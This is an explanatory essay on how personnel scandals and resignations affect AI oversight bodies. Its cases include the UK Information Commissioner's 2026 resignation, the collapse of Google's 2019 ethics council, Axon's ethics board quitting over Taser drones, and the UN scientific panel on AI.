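# How personnel scandals affect the stability and credibility of AI oversight institutions

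## AI oversight bodies and the kinds of scandal that disrupt them

AI oversight bodies examine, advise on or restrain how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. They include regulators that can fine companies and panels that can only publish reports. Many are at most a few years old, and some depend heavily on one or two well-known people.

A personnel scandal is a public controversy over the conduct, ties or views of someone who serves on an AI oversight body. In 2019 one such scandal ended Google's outside ethics council less than two weeks after its launch, and in 2026 the head of the UK's data protection regulator lost his job over another. Some people expect these scandals to weaken oversight, some expect friendlier overseers to move in, and others expect the embarrassment to produce better rules. Who is right probably depends a good deal on who appoints the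 body's members, who can remove them, and what the body can force anyone to do.

### Five kinds of body

A statutory regulator gets its powers from legislation. In Europe, data protection authorities do much of the work on AI because so many AI systems use personal data. The UK's authority can demand information, carry out assessments, interview people, order changes and impose fines. It does each by serving a formal notice, which the recipient can appeal, according to the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

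Until September 2026, these powers all belonged to one person, the Information Commissioner, an arrangement lawyers call a corporation sole. The Crown appointed the Commissioner for a single term of up to seven years, and the *Data Protection Act 2018* gave the Commissioner strong protection against dismissal. The monarch could remove a Commissioner only if both Houses of Parliament asked for it. Neither House could debate the motion until a minister had reported to it that the Commissioner was guilty of serious misconduct or no longer met the conditions for the job. A board, the Information Commission, has since taken over these powers. It has 3 to 14 members, and the Secretary of State appoints the non-executive ones after consulting the chair.

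Government testing institutes, which study advanced AI models and report their findings to officials, have no such protection. The UK's AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), develops tests and supports technical standards. Neither institute's stated task includes ordering companies to do anything. Both sit inside ordinary government departments, and the executive can appoint and replace their heads without legislative approval. It can also move a whole institute, as the UK government did in July 2026 when it transferred the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. The transfer was one item in a much larger reorganisation, set out in *Machinery of Government changes*.

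A company advisory panel is the weakest kind of oversight body, because the company picks the members, chooses the questions and can close the panel at any time. The panel cannot force the company to act, so its members' only real leverage is that they can embarrass the company by resigning. Google asked the eight members of its 2019 council for advice on matters such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias, and then ended the council, as Time reported.

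A company's board of directors has legal power over that company only. It can dismiss the chief executive, as the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did with Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within a week, which shows that objections from staff and investors can limit a board's power in practice. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and can vote them out, but in a nonprofit like the one that controlled OpenAI at the time, the sitting directors choose and remove one another, so a quarrel inside the board can change who controls the nonprofit.

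The last kind is the international expert panel, and the main example is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints for three years. The first call drew more than 2,600 applications. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and for as long as they serve, but the resolution contains no procedure for removing a member and does not say who could decide to do so. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and left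 the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

Oversight bodies with less power to compel depend more on people believing them. A company must answer a data protection regulator's notices even if it has a low opinion of the regulator, but no one is required to read a UN report. When the General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the UK's representative said that trust in the panel's independence and rigour was essential if anyone was to use its reports (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not yet done enough to earn that trust.

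Testing institutes are somewhere in between, because they can draw on the powers of their parent department. In June 2026 the US government made the AI company Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues note that it did this through an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. An institute that loses credibility may lose its influence over such decisions, even if its testing continues unchanged.

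### What sets off a scandal

The causes fall into four groups.

- Misconduct is bad behaviour in the job, most often towards colleagues. John Edwards, the UK Information Commissioner, resigned in June 2026 after a workplace investigation and admitted to attempts at humour that caused offence, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*.
- Misuse of money covers improper expenses, travel and contracts. Accusations about spending reached the board of Italy's data protection authority.
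- A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an overseer's judgement. The overseer need not have done anything wrong, or even have been biased.
- Objectionable views or associations are what the person believes, or the company they keep. Hundreds of Google employees petitioned against one member of the 2019 council, the president of a conservative think tank, over her positions on gay and transgender people.

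A case can belong to several groups, but the grouping is useful because the type of scandal affects how it can end. An investigator can find out whether someone bullied staff or padded an expense claim, but in a conflict of interest people often agree on the facts and argue about whether they matter. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, and in September 2026 took a job at Anthropic while intending to remain chair. ARIA oversees nobody, so this was not an oversight scandal, but it shows the difficulty. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, but Clifford still gave up the chair five days after starting the new job. He did so because Members of Parliament did not accept the department's judgement, not because any hidden fact had come out.

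Scandals over a member's views are harder still to resolve, since everyone knows what the member thinks and there is nothing to investigate. The dispute is over whether someone with those views belongs on the panel. These scandals seem likely to end when one side gives way, and it is hard to imagine a finding that both sides would accept.

### Departures that only look like scandals

Overseers also leave for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. In a protest resignation, overseers resign because they object to what the institution or company is doing. In a political removal, a government or company dismisses an overseer over policy or loyalty, whatever reason it gives in public.

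These cases can all look the same from outside, with a short statement, a vacant post and an acting head. The official wording does little to distinguish them. UK law allowed an Information Commissioner to leave before the end of the term either through removal at Parliament's request or by asking to go. Edwards left at his own request, although investigators had upheld multiple allegations against him, so Parliament's elaborate removal procedure was never used. Clifford presented the ARIA departure as a personal decision, while The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced it. In Stan's view, the same facts support either version.

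Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July 2026, three months after taking over, and the reason is harder to determine. Axios, in *Scoop*, quoted no accusation against Fall and no complaint by Fall against the government. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary, which may be the full explanation. A political removal can also be mistaken for a personnel scandal, since a government that wants to remove an overseer for political reasons has a motive to look for an irregular expense claim.

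Comparing scandals with protest resignations and political removals helps to separate the effects of a vacancy from those of disgrace. All three leave a vacancy, but only a scandal also disgraces the person who left, and perhaps whoever appointed them. A protest resignation tends to embarrass the company or government instead. If a body's work slows by about the same amount after all three, the vacancy is the likely cause. If public trust falls after scandals but not after protest resignations, the disgrace is the cause.

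### Three claims and what each predicts

The pessimistic claim is that scandals reduce a body's capacity to do its work. If so, we would expect posts to stay empty for longer, acting heads to stay on for months, and investigations to become fewer and slower. A board might also lose its quorum, the minimum number of members needed to make a valid decision. We would expect worse damage where one person holds all the powers than where a board shares them. Total case counts can hide the damage, because staff may keep closing routine complaints at the usual rate while a difficult case against a large company waits for someone with the authority or courage to approve it.

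Another claim is that a scandal leads to a friendlier replacement, meaning a successor who is closer than the predecessor was to the company or government under oversight. Testing this would require comparing the two people's careers, funding and public statements, and later their decisions in the role. A successor's industry past is little evidence on its own, because ties to industry are common in these bodies even without a scandal. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Oweke counts four people among the UN panel's forty members whose main job is at a large US technology company. Any shift toward friendlier successors ought to show up mostly where the party under oversight picks the successor, as a company does for its own advisory panel.

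If scandals improve accountability, as optimists claim, they should lead to independent investigations with published findings, and to new rules on disclosure, complaints or removal that address the failing. A rule that someone later applies to an awkward case is much stronger evidence of improvement than a mere promise to learn lessons.

These claims conflict less than they seem to because they concern different periods. Capacity should suffer in the first weeks and months after a scandal. Appointing a replacement may take a year, and new rules usually come later still, after an inquiry. The same regulator could stall in the spring, get a more accommodating head in the autumn and have a better complaints procedure the following year. Someone who observed only the first three months would find evidence only for the pessimists' claim.

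### Why before and after can mislead

Comparing a body's record before and after a scandal may not show what effect the scandal had, because the body may have been failing already and the scandal may be another result of that failure.

Comparing a regulator's output after a scandal with its earlier average can mislead if output was already changing. Suppose a regulator issues 100, 90, 80 and 70 decisions in four successive quarters, then its head resigns in disgrace and it issues 60 in the next. That is 29% below the previous year's average of 85, but the existing decline of ten decisions a quarter would have brought output to 60 anyway, so on these numbers the resignation had no effect. The same comparison can understate a scandal's damage if the body was already recovering when its head left.

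It is not yet clear whether the problems at the UK regulator were limited to its head, Edwards, or extended to the organisation. Nandy (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* that the investigation into Edwards had dealt with one individual and had not examined the wider organisational conditions. Nandy therefore appointed a barrister, Karon Monaghan, to review those conditions and report in early 2027.

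In the same months, the government also broke up the department that had sponsored the regulator and gave that role to a different one. Then, on 30 September, the new board replaced the single Commissioner. The scandal did not cause that last reform, because Parliament had passed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which abolished the Commissioner's office, in June 2025, eight months before the investigation began. The government did set up Monaghan's review in response to the affair.

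Publicly known scandals are also a biased sample of misconduct. The regulator commissioned the investigation into its own head. A body where staff are afraid to complain, or where nobody follows up on complaints, may have worse conduct and no scandal. Bodies with public scandals could therefore be better run, at least in how they handle complaints, than some bodies without them, and a simple comparison between the two groups would miss that.

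Some AI oversight bodies have little or no record from before their scandals. Google's council never began operating. The UN panel was seven months into its first term when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed AI companies. These records are too short to show a trend, so researchers have to compare these bodies with similar ones that had no scandal, or with older institutions in other fields.

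## How company ethics panels break up

Google's ethics council broke up before its first meeting, while the AI ethics board at Axon, the American maker of Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, broke up after four years of regular work. Both were advisory panels, and each company had picked its panel's first members. The dispute at Google was a personnel scandal over who sat on the council. Most of Axon's board members resigned in protest at what the company was doing, and their own conduct was not in dispute.

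### Nine days at Google

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC, on 26 March 2019. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council's eight members would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google would publish a summary of the discussions. The members had varied backgrounds. Alessandro Acquisti studied privacy at Carnegie Mellon University, Joanna Bryson was an AI researcher at the University of Bath, and Luciano Floridi was a philosopher at Oxford. William Burns was a retired diplomat. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The other two were a mathematician and a computer scientist.

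Acquisti was the first to leave, turning down the seat four days after the announcement and writing on Twitter that this was not "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". Acquisti did not mention James there, and Gizmodo could not tell whether the growing row had influenced the decision.

The next day Google employees launched a petition to remove James, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that 855 employees and 143 outsiders had signed by the evening of 1 April. By the end of the week, counts of employee signatures ranged from 2,300 to 2,500, and Common Dreams (2019) reported more than 300 outside supporters.

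The petitioners made two main arguments. The first was that James was hostile to transgender people, gay people and immigrants, and that by appointing her Google was treating those views as a valid contribution to its decisions. Somebody at Google had defended the choice as "diversity of thought", and the petitioners answered that this turned the language of diversity into a weapon. Their second argument was that representatives of the groups AI harms should be at the centre of decisions. They wrote that some systems fail to recognise transgender people or to "see" women of colour, and that police and armies use other systems against people who already have little power.

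Gibbens also drew objections. Choosing a defence contractor was provocative because Google had recently dropped a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its employees protested. But the petition asked only for James's removal.

MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have picked James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right. It inferred this from timing, because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was meeting President Trump at about the same time. James's own account loosely fits this explanation. She took the invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly, and she mentioned reports that its search results were biased against conservatives.

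Two members, Floridi and Bryson, criticised Google's handling of the council but chose to stay. Floridi had not known who the other members would be and agreed with the petitioners that James should not be there. Floridi also said Google had "misjudged" what representation meant, but thought it wrong to resign "before even trying" and promised to argue against James from inside the council. Bryson told The Register that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions, and would have tried to change James's mind in the meetings.

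On 4 April Google ended the council, explaining in a note added to its announcement that the council could not function as Google had wanted "in the current environment". Bryson had been waiting to see whether Google would defend its choice or correct it, and was surprised that it did neither.

James replied a week later in the Washington Post with *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), in which she accused Google of giving in to a "rage mob". She found it odd to be called a bigot as a 69-year-old black woman. At 12, she had been among the first black children at an all-white school in Richmond, where white pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote that the other members had lost the chance to ask her about what they might see as a contradiction between her policy views and her acceptance of every human being. She also asked how Google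 could now expect conservatives to defend it against hostile regulation.

James and the petitioners were mostly arguing about different things. In her article, James defended having a conservative on the panel but did not directly address a charge made by an employee who helped draft the petition. The employee had told MIT Technology Review that James was more than a conservative voice, because she denied that transgender people exist.

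### Whether removing James would have saved the council

Google could have done what the petitioners asked. With Acquisti gone too, six members would have remained, and at least two of them had publicly said they wanted to continue. The first meeting was weeks away. Bryson (2019) writes in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that the members were going to spend a full day testing Google's draft policy on facial recognition, which was at least a quarter of the time the company wanted from them.

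If Google had removed only James, the council could probably have met in April. But the remaining members would have known that Google's employees could get an outside adviser removed by petition, and the objections to Gibbens were already public. Conservatives would have had the same grievance that James expressed, or a stronger one, because Google would have singled her out.

Removing James would also have left the council's design unchanged. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected the views of a dozen outside experts, several of whom thought the trouble started well before the petition. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University pointed out that Google had never explained how it chose the members, and doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of any product. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, said it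 was a huge mistake not to tell people who they would be working with. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a panel needs the authority to reject projects. AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who called a seat on the council "an unpaid, toothless position".

Bryson replied that critics had misunderstood the council's purpose. She said it was meant to bring in people Google would never employ and have them attack its plans, not to serve as an ethics board or control the company. She thought Google had chosen well for that purpose, since the members were outspoken, well informed and unlikely to agree.

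This is a reasonable defence of the council as a source of advice, and a day of hard questions might have improved the facial recognition policy. Even on this defence, though, Google could have kept the policy if the members had found it badly wrong. They could then only have complained in public, and they would have needed the public to take them seriously, which was already difficult by the first week of April. Removing James might have restored some of their credibility, but it would not have given the council any way to make Google follow its advice.

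### What Google put in its place

Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions" but continued to make decisions through internal committees it had set up before the scandal. On the day the external council launched, 9to5Google (2019) reported that a "responsible innovation team" made the first assessment and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. A few days after the external council closed, The Star contrasted it with Google's internal oversight in the headline *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019).

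Google says its internal committees do turn business down. According to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, the executive council agreed in 2018 not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until the company had worked through important technical and policy questions. In 2019 a committee in the cloud business rejected products that would judge people's creditworthiness, because they might discriminate by race or gender. Another cloud committee consists of four senior executives, who must all approve an early custom project before it can go ahead. The outside council would have had no comparable veto. Google had also made its biggest decision on facial recognition months before ATEAC existed, so the day of testing that Bryson missed would have affected a narrower question than it might seem.

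By 2026 the structure had changed again, but its top bodies were still internal. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, that approves model releases. An "AGI Futures Council", made up of Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. In this account, outsiders take part mainly as testers. Before releasing its Gemini 3 model, Google gave early access to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from independent firms, including Apollo Research.

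A personnel scandal is much less likely to wreck this arrangement. A controversy over one employee of a testing firm would not stop Google's reviews, and few people outside the company know which executives sit on its committees. That secrecy also means few outsiders can object to a bad appointment or learn that a committee member disagreed. Testers can tell Google a good deal about how a model behaves, but Google's executives decide whether to build a product at all, which is closer to the kind of question ATEAC might have discussed.

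### Axon's board and the armed drone

Axon's AI ethics board, set up in 2018, had much better working conditions than Google's council. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes two-day meetings with the chief executive, Rick Smith, and his engineers. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Members signed confidentiality agreements covering products in development, but they could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public. The company also accepted operating principles that included consulting the board as early as possible in a new product's development.

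The members of Axon's ethics board could not approve or block anything. Many of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited had refused to join, partly because of the confidentiality agreements, and had published an open letter criticising the board's composition and rules. The members said they regretted this. Axon later added people whom the first members had suggested and the existing board had ratified.

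The arrangement produced results for some years. In June 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed to keep it off them. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that worked with the board, reported in *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* that Axon accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, its camera system for police cars, after a series of meetings in 2020. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting material from social media. It may have had commercial reasons for some of these decisions, but the board's members regarded them as evidence of their influence.

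In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it wanted to build a Taser that police could mount on a drone or a robot, a plan called Project ION. The members spent more than a year on it. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) explains that the members considered only the use that seemed easiest to defend. A Taser works only to about 25 feet, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser close enough without risking an officer's life, and might save the life of the person it hit. Every member thought this benefit was serious enough to study.

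They then designed a trial with strict limits. A supervisor would have to confirm that each use was lawful before the weapon could fire, and the weapon could never be autonomous. Police forces would need legislators' approval and would have to publish a report after every use. Axon would have to be able to disable the product if a customer misused it. The company also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence, and the results were mixed. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used force 10% more often overall, without using their guns any less, though incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. A British study found a 23% increase in the use of force on shifts with Taser-carrying officers, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first.

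In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial, even assuming Axon would accept every safeguard. All the members said the decision was difficult. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway and were starting to write a public report on their reasons.

On 24 May, a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. The following Tuesday night, the board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, called an emergency online meeting, according to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman later said he had begged Smith not to announce anything without consulting the board. On 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It planned to install them in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras that could stream live to the police. The board had never examined this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant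 live surveillance.

Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accept that their role was only advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but say they resigned because the company had rushed ahead with a far broader drone plan and broken its commitment to consult them. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings.

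The vote count supports their claim that they resigned over more than losing an argument. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had been willing to let police test an armed drone under strict controls but would not stay on a board that Axon had bypassed.

Smith argued that the drone could stop a gunman within seconds. He compared drones in schools to fire sprinklers, which prevent a catastrophe or limit its worst effects. A human operator, not software, would decide when to fire. On the day of the resignations, Smith took questions on Reddit and estimated that 50 to 100 drones would cost as much as one armed guard, according to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*.

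In response to a shareholder proposal to abandon the drones, Axon later estimated that a better handheld Taser could prevent about 40% of fatal shootings by American police, that officers could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of cases, and that the two together might prevent up to 72%. The company did not explain the analysis when journalists asked about it. Even if the estimates are right, they concern shootings by police officers, the problem the board had spent a year on, and are not evidence that a drone could stop a school shooting.

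### What happened after the resignations

Axon halted the project within days, and the board disbanded soon afterwards. Some early coverage overstated the halt by describing the drone as cancelled. According to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, Axon was promoting armed drones again at its own conference in January 2023. In April it said on its website that it saw "opportunities to explore" robots with less-lethal weapons over a longer period. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles for military and police use, some of which carried a device that distracts people with noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

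The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* followed these events and put the critics' questions to Axon, which replied that it had no armed drone for sale and was still at an early stage. It said that interest was greatest in uses that could save the lives of officers and the public, and that substantial work remained to put the right ethical measures in place. Axon did not mention schools in that answer, so the resignations may have moved the project back towards something like police use as well as delaying it, though Axon did not attribute either change to them.

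Axon created a new panel, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. Its members are academics, community leaders and restorative justice advocates from the United States and Britain. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the council independent and says it reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. The old board also found that it could not examine everything Axon made, so this limit is not in itself a step down. The change in leadership is more significant, because an outside law professor chaired the old board, while an Axon executive vice president led the new council when The Markup examined it in 2023.

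The new council was also less open at first. The Markup could find no public reports from it and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports no longer seemed to be on Axon's website. Axon declined to make council members available for interview. It has since published a year-end report for 2023 and a broader company report for 2024, which covers the work of both the council and Axon's own community team. These reports show that the council kept working and give the public some information about what it does, but they are a weaker check on Axon than reports written by the council itself would be.

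None of this proves that the new members are softer on Axon than the old ones. Proving that would require comparing the members and their advice. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which submitted the shareholder proposal on drones, made the simpler complaint that Smith had still not committed to following the new council's advice, and he had made no such commitment to its predecessor either.

Facial recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces, a trial in which up to 50 officers could take part until the end of the month, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The software compared people near the officer with a list of 6,341 people the police had already flagged. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) adds that the software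 would run in the background and report nothing to the officer wearing the camera. The police and Axon said they would delete images that did not match, and that Axon could not see the police database.

The 2019 board had said that facial recognition was not currently good enough and had left open whether it could ever be acceptable on body cameras, so Axon did not break a permanent promise by returning to it. For any future use, the board required far greater accuracy, equal performance across races and genders, and evidence of benefits, and it said no city should adopt the technology without an open democratic process. In Smith (2025), *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Axon's chief executive presents the return as consistent with this position. He writes that Axon paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready and was now resuming its evaluation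 with the same commitment to put ethics before deployment. He also described the Edmonton trial as "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch.

A company can hardly show that a system works in the street without trying it there, so the trial is defensible on accuracy and benefits. It is harder to reconcile with the condition about public debate. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the Edmonton police had not obtained approval for the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. In 2019 Friedman had raised his objections with Smith and his engineers in a private meeting before the company decided, but six years later he raised them with a reporter, after the cameras were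 already in use.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described this trade-off in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight if the organisation believes that the people complaining might leave and would be missed. But once they have left, they can no longer complain from inside, and the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go.

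Axon's board had spent four years trying to influence the company from within, and the possibility that members would resign probably helped. A company that sells to police forces benefits from being able to say that civil liberties experts have examined its products, and would lose that benefit if they resigned. In June 2022, nine members resigned together and gave their reasons publicly while the announcement was still in the news. Axon stopped the project within days, after a private 8–4 vote had failed to stop it.

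But the board members could resign only once, so this option was gone when Axon bought a drone company a year later. They had also lost their early view of Axon's plans. On the board, they had advised on unannounced products and sometimes changed them before launch. Their confidentiality agreements still applied, so the product information in their January 2023 report was limited to what Axon had already made public.

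A made-up example shows when panel members should resign together. Suppose a panel expects to review ten equally important company decisions and has a 30% chance of changing each one. If the members stay, they can expect to change three. If they resign, they have a 90% chance of stopping one bad project but lose all later influence, so resigning is worth 0.9 of a decision and they should stay. But if the company has begun to ignore them and their chance of changing each decision has dropped to 5%, staying is worth only half a decision and they do better to resign. Real decisions are not equally important, so the chance to stop one very dangerous project could also justify resigning.

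The disagreement over whether Axon's board members did the right thing is largely about which of these situations they were in. Their record up to 2021 looks like the first. The June 2022 announcement convinced them, with good reason, that they were in the second, since Axon had bypassed them on probably the most serious question they had handled. The three who did not resign had no lasting influence either, because the board soon ceased to exist. It might have survived if the others had stayed, but its members would have accepted being ignored.

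Members who stay also run a risk, because their objections may be tolerated without changing anything. Hirschman saw this happen to American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as licensed dissenters, who could object freely and predictably while the policy continued. Floridi's plan at Google was a sensible attempt to avoid this. He meant to argue from inside first, and thought resignation might become the only solution if he made no difference. He would still have had to decide how many arguments to lose before resigning.

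At Google, Acquisti's exit on its own changed little. The council ended under pressure from employees who stayed in their jobs and complained together. They had more leverage than any outside adviser because Google relies on its engineers every day, while the council was needed for only four meetings a year. Employees had already used that leverage against the Pentagon contract, and KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* noted that they had been more successful at this than workers elsewhere in the industry.

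Even very valuable employees cannot threaten to quit over every dispute. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee's account, describes trying to enlist Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, in February 2026 against the company's work for US immigration enforcement. The writer thought that losing Dean would be a disaster for Google, and wondered why someone with so much leverage had not already stopped the contracts. The writer concluded that this was partly because a chief scientist cannot keep getting his way by threatening to quit. Dean suggested writing to several senior people, starting with Pichai.

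## How a regulator works when its only head is under investigation

The company panels ended when members resigned or the company abandoned them. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could not end that way in 2026, because its powers and duties came from an Act of Parliament and continued whoever was in charge. But all those powers legally belonged to one man, John Edwards, who was under workplace investigation from February to June.

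### Whose powers they were

The ICO's work on AI included an investigation, opened in March 2025, into how TikTok's recommendation software uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds. The ICO was also writing a statutory code of practice on AI under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also replaced the Commissioner with a board. *The ICO at a Crossroads* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the code arguably the most significant regulatory work the ICO will produce in this parliament. The ICO has to decide whether the code gives companies detailed rules or broad principles, and where its own authority ends and that of another regulator, such as Ofcom, begins. Those choices depend a good deal on who leads the office.

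As a corporation sole, the Commissioner was legally the whole regulator, so a fine was the Commissioner's even if Edwards had never seen the file. The law let Edwards authorise his staff to use his powers. He signed the latest list of authorisations on 9 July 2025, and the ICO (2025) published it as its scheme of delegation. The scheme gave most powers to staff well below him in the organisation.

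| Power | Most junior staff who could use it |
|---|---|
| Reprimand an organisation | Case officers |
| Demand information or issue an enforcement notice | Team managers and senior officers |
| Impose a fine for breaking data protection law | Heads of department |
| Prepare and issue codes of practice | Deputy commissioners |
| Report to Parliament, prepare the accounts, appoint deputy commissioners | The Commissioner alone |

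The scheme was in place seven months before the ICO needed it. It let staff keep their delegated powers if the Commissioner was unable to act or the post was vacant. In either case, the powers reserved for the Commissioner passed to Paul Arnold, a deputy commissioner and the interim chief executive. If Arnold was also unavailable, they passed to the other deputy, Emily Keaney.

### From 26 February to 19 June

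In February 2026 Edwards told a privacy conference in London that he would chair the new board, Linkomies reported in *ICO has to prioritise its functions*. On 26 February he stepped back from his duties so that an independent investigator could look into complaints about his conduct.

He did this voluntarily, and the ICO needed him to because nobody had the power to suspend him. The ICO did not employ him, and the rules on his tenure allowed only for him to resign or for Parliament to seek his removal. He agreed to stay out of the ICO's offices, not to represent it in public, and to have no contact with staff except Arnold and his own private office. Arnold set out these terms in a letter to MPs, which Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chief Executive Officer, relating to ICO Governance* (2026) quotes. Edwards kept his £200,000 salary, which comes to about £60,000 for the period before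 he resigned. He had also moved back to New Zealand, according to The Record's *UK's information commissioner resigns over ‘inappropriate humour’*.

The ICO did not at first reveal why Edwards was away. Arnold later said this was to protect everyone involved and the investigation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which sponsored the ICO, knew about the arrangements from the start. On 4 March, six days after Edwards stepped back and before the investigation was public, a committee of MPs debated the regulations for the move to a board. One of them asked a DSIT minister how the change would affect the Commissioner's personal responsibilities and accountability. Parallel Parliament's *Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

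The investigation became public through press reports over a weekend in late April. Arnold wrote to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 28 April, two months after Edwards stepped back. There were good reasons to keep the investigation confidential while the investigator gathered evidence, but the Commissioner was accountable to Parliament, and the government knew about it long before the committee received that letter.

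On 10 June the ICO (2026) announced that the investigator had found "a case to answer" and that Edwards was temporarily unable to act. "A case to answer" usually means that there is enough evidence to require a response, so the outcome sounded more provisional than it was. Nine days later Edwards resigned, and the ICO (2026) said the investigation had made clear that his behaviour fell short of what the public could expect from an official. DSIT's Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, wrote to the committee that the investigator had upheld multiple allegations. Several women had told the investigator that they felt "offended, shocked and uncomfortable" after dealing with Edwards, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State, re* (2026).

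Edwards rejected part of this. *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (Markson, 2026) quotes his resignation statement, in which he said he had not agreed with how the investigation was conducted. The quoted passages don't include his reasons. He accepted that he had shown poor judgement and made "attempts at humour that were inappropriate and caused offence", and that his position had become untenable. So he disputed the process and the seriousness of his conduct more than whether anything had happened. Kendall replied that she had seen evidence of "vulgar and highly sexualised language" and was extremely concerned that he still described it as misplaced humour.

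On 8 July Kendall told the committee that the investigator had found "sexual harassment and bullying". She also said that Edwards was preparing to serve legal papers on a woman at the ICO who had raised concerns about him (Lago, 2026, *Former information commissioner seeks to sue woman who voiced concerns*).

### What Arnold could and could not do

Edwards was absent between 26 February and 10 June, but he was not legally unable to act. The ICO's position was that he remained available if needed. Staff could still issue reprimands, notices and fines under the scheme, but the reserved powers stayed with Edwards. The Record's account suggests that Arnold took over the Commissioner's responsibilities when Edwards stepped back, but the ICO's annual report dates the transfer of the reserved powers to 10 June. On 8 June, DSIT had made Arnold temporary acting accounting officer, the person who answers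 for the office's public money.

For fifteen weeks, the only person who could approve a report to Parliament had agreed to stay out of the building. This probably did little harm because the ICO's accounts were not due to the public auditor until the end of August, and by then Arnold could sign them. If the investigation had lasted through the summer, the ICO would have had to ask Edwards to approve the accounts or treat him as unable to act before there was any finding against him. The legal provision on deputies does not specify who decides that a Commissioner is unable to act, so an uncooperative Commissioner could have made this much harder.

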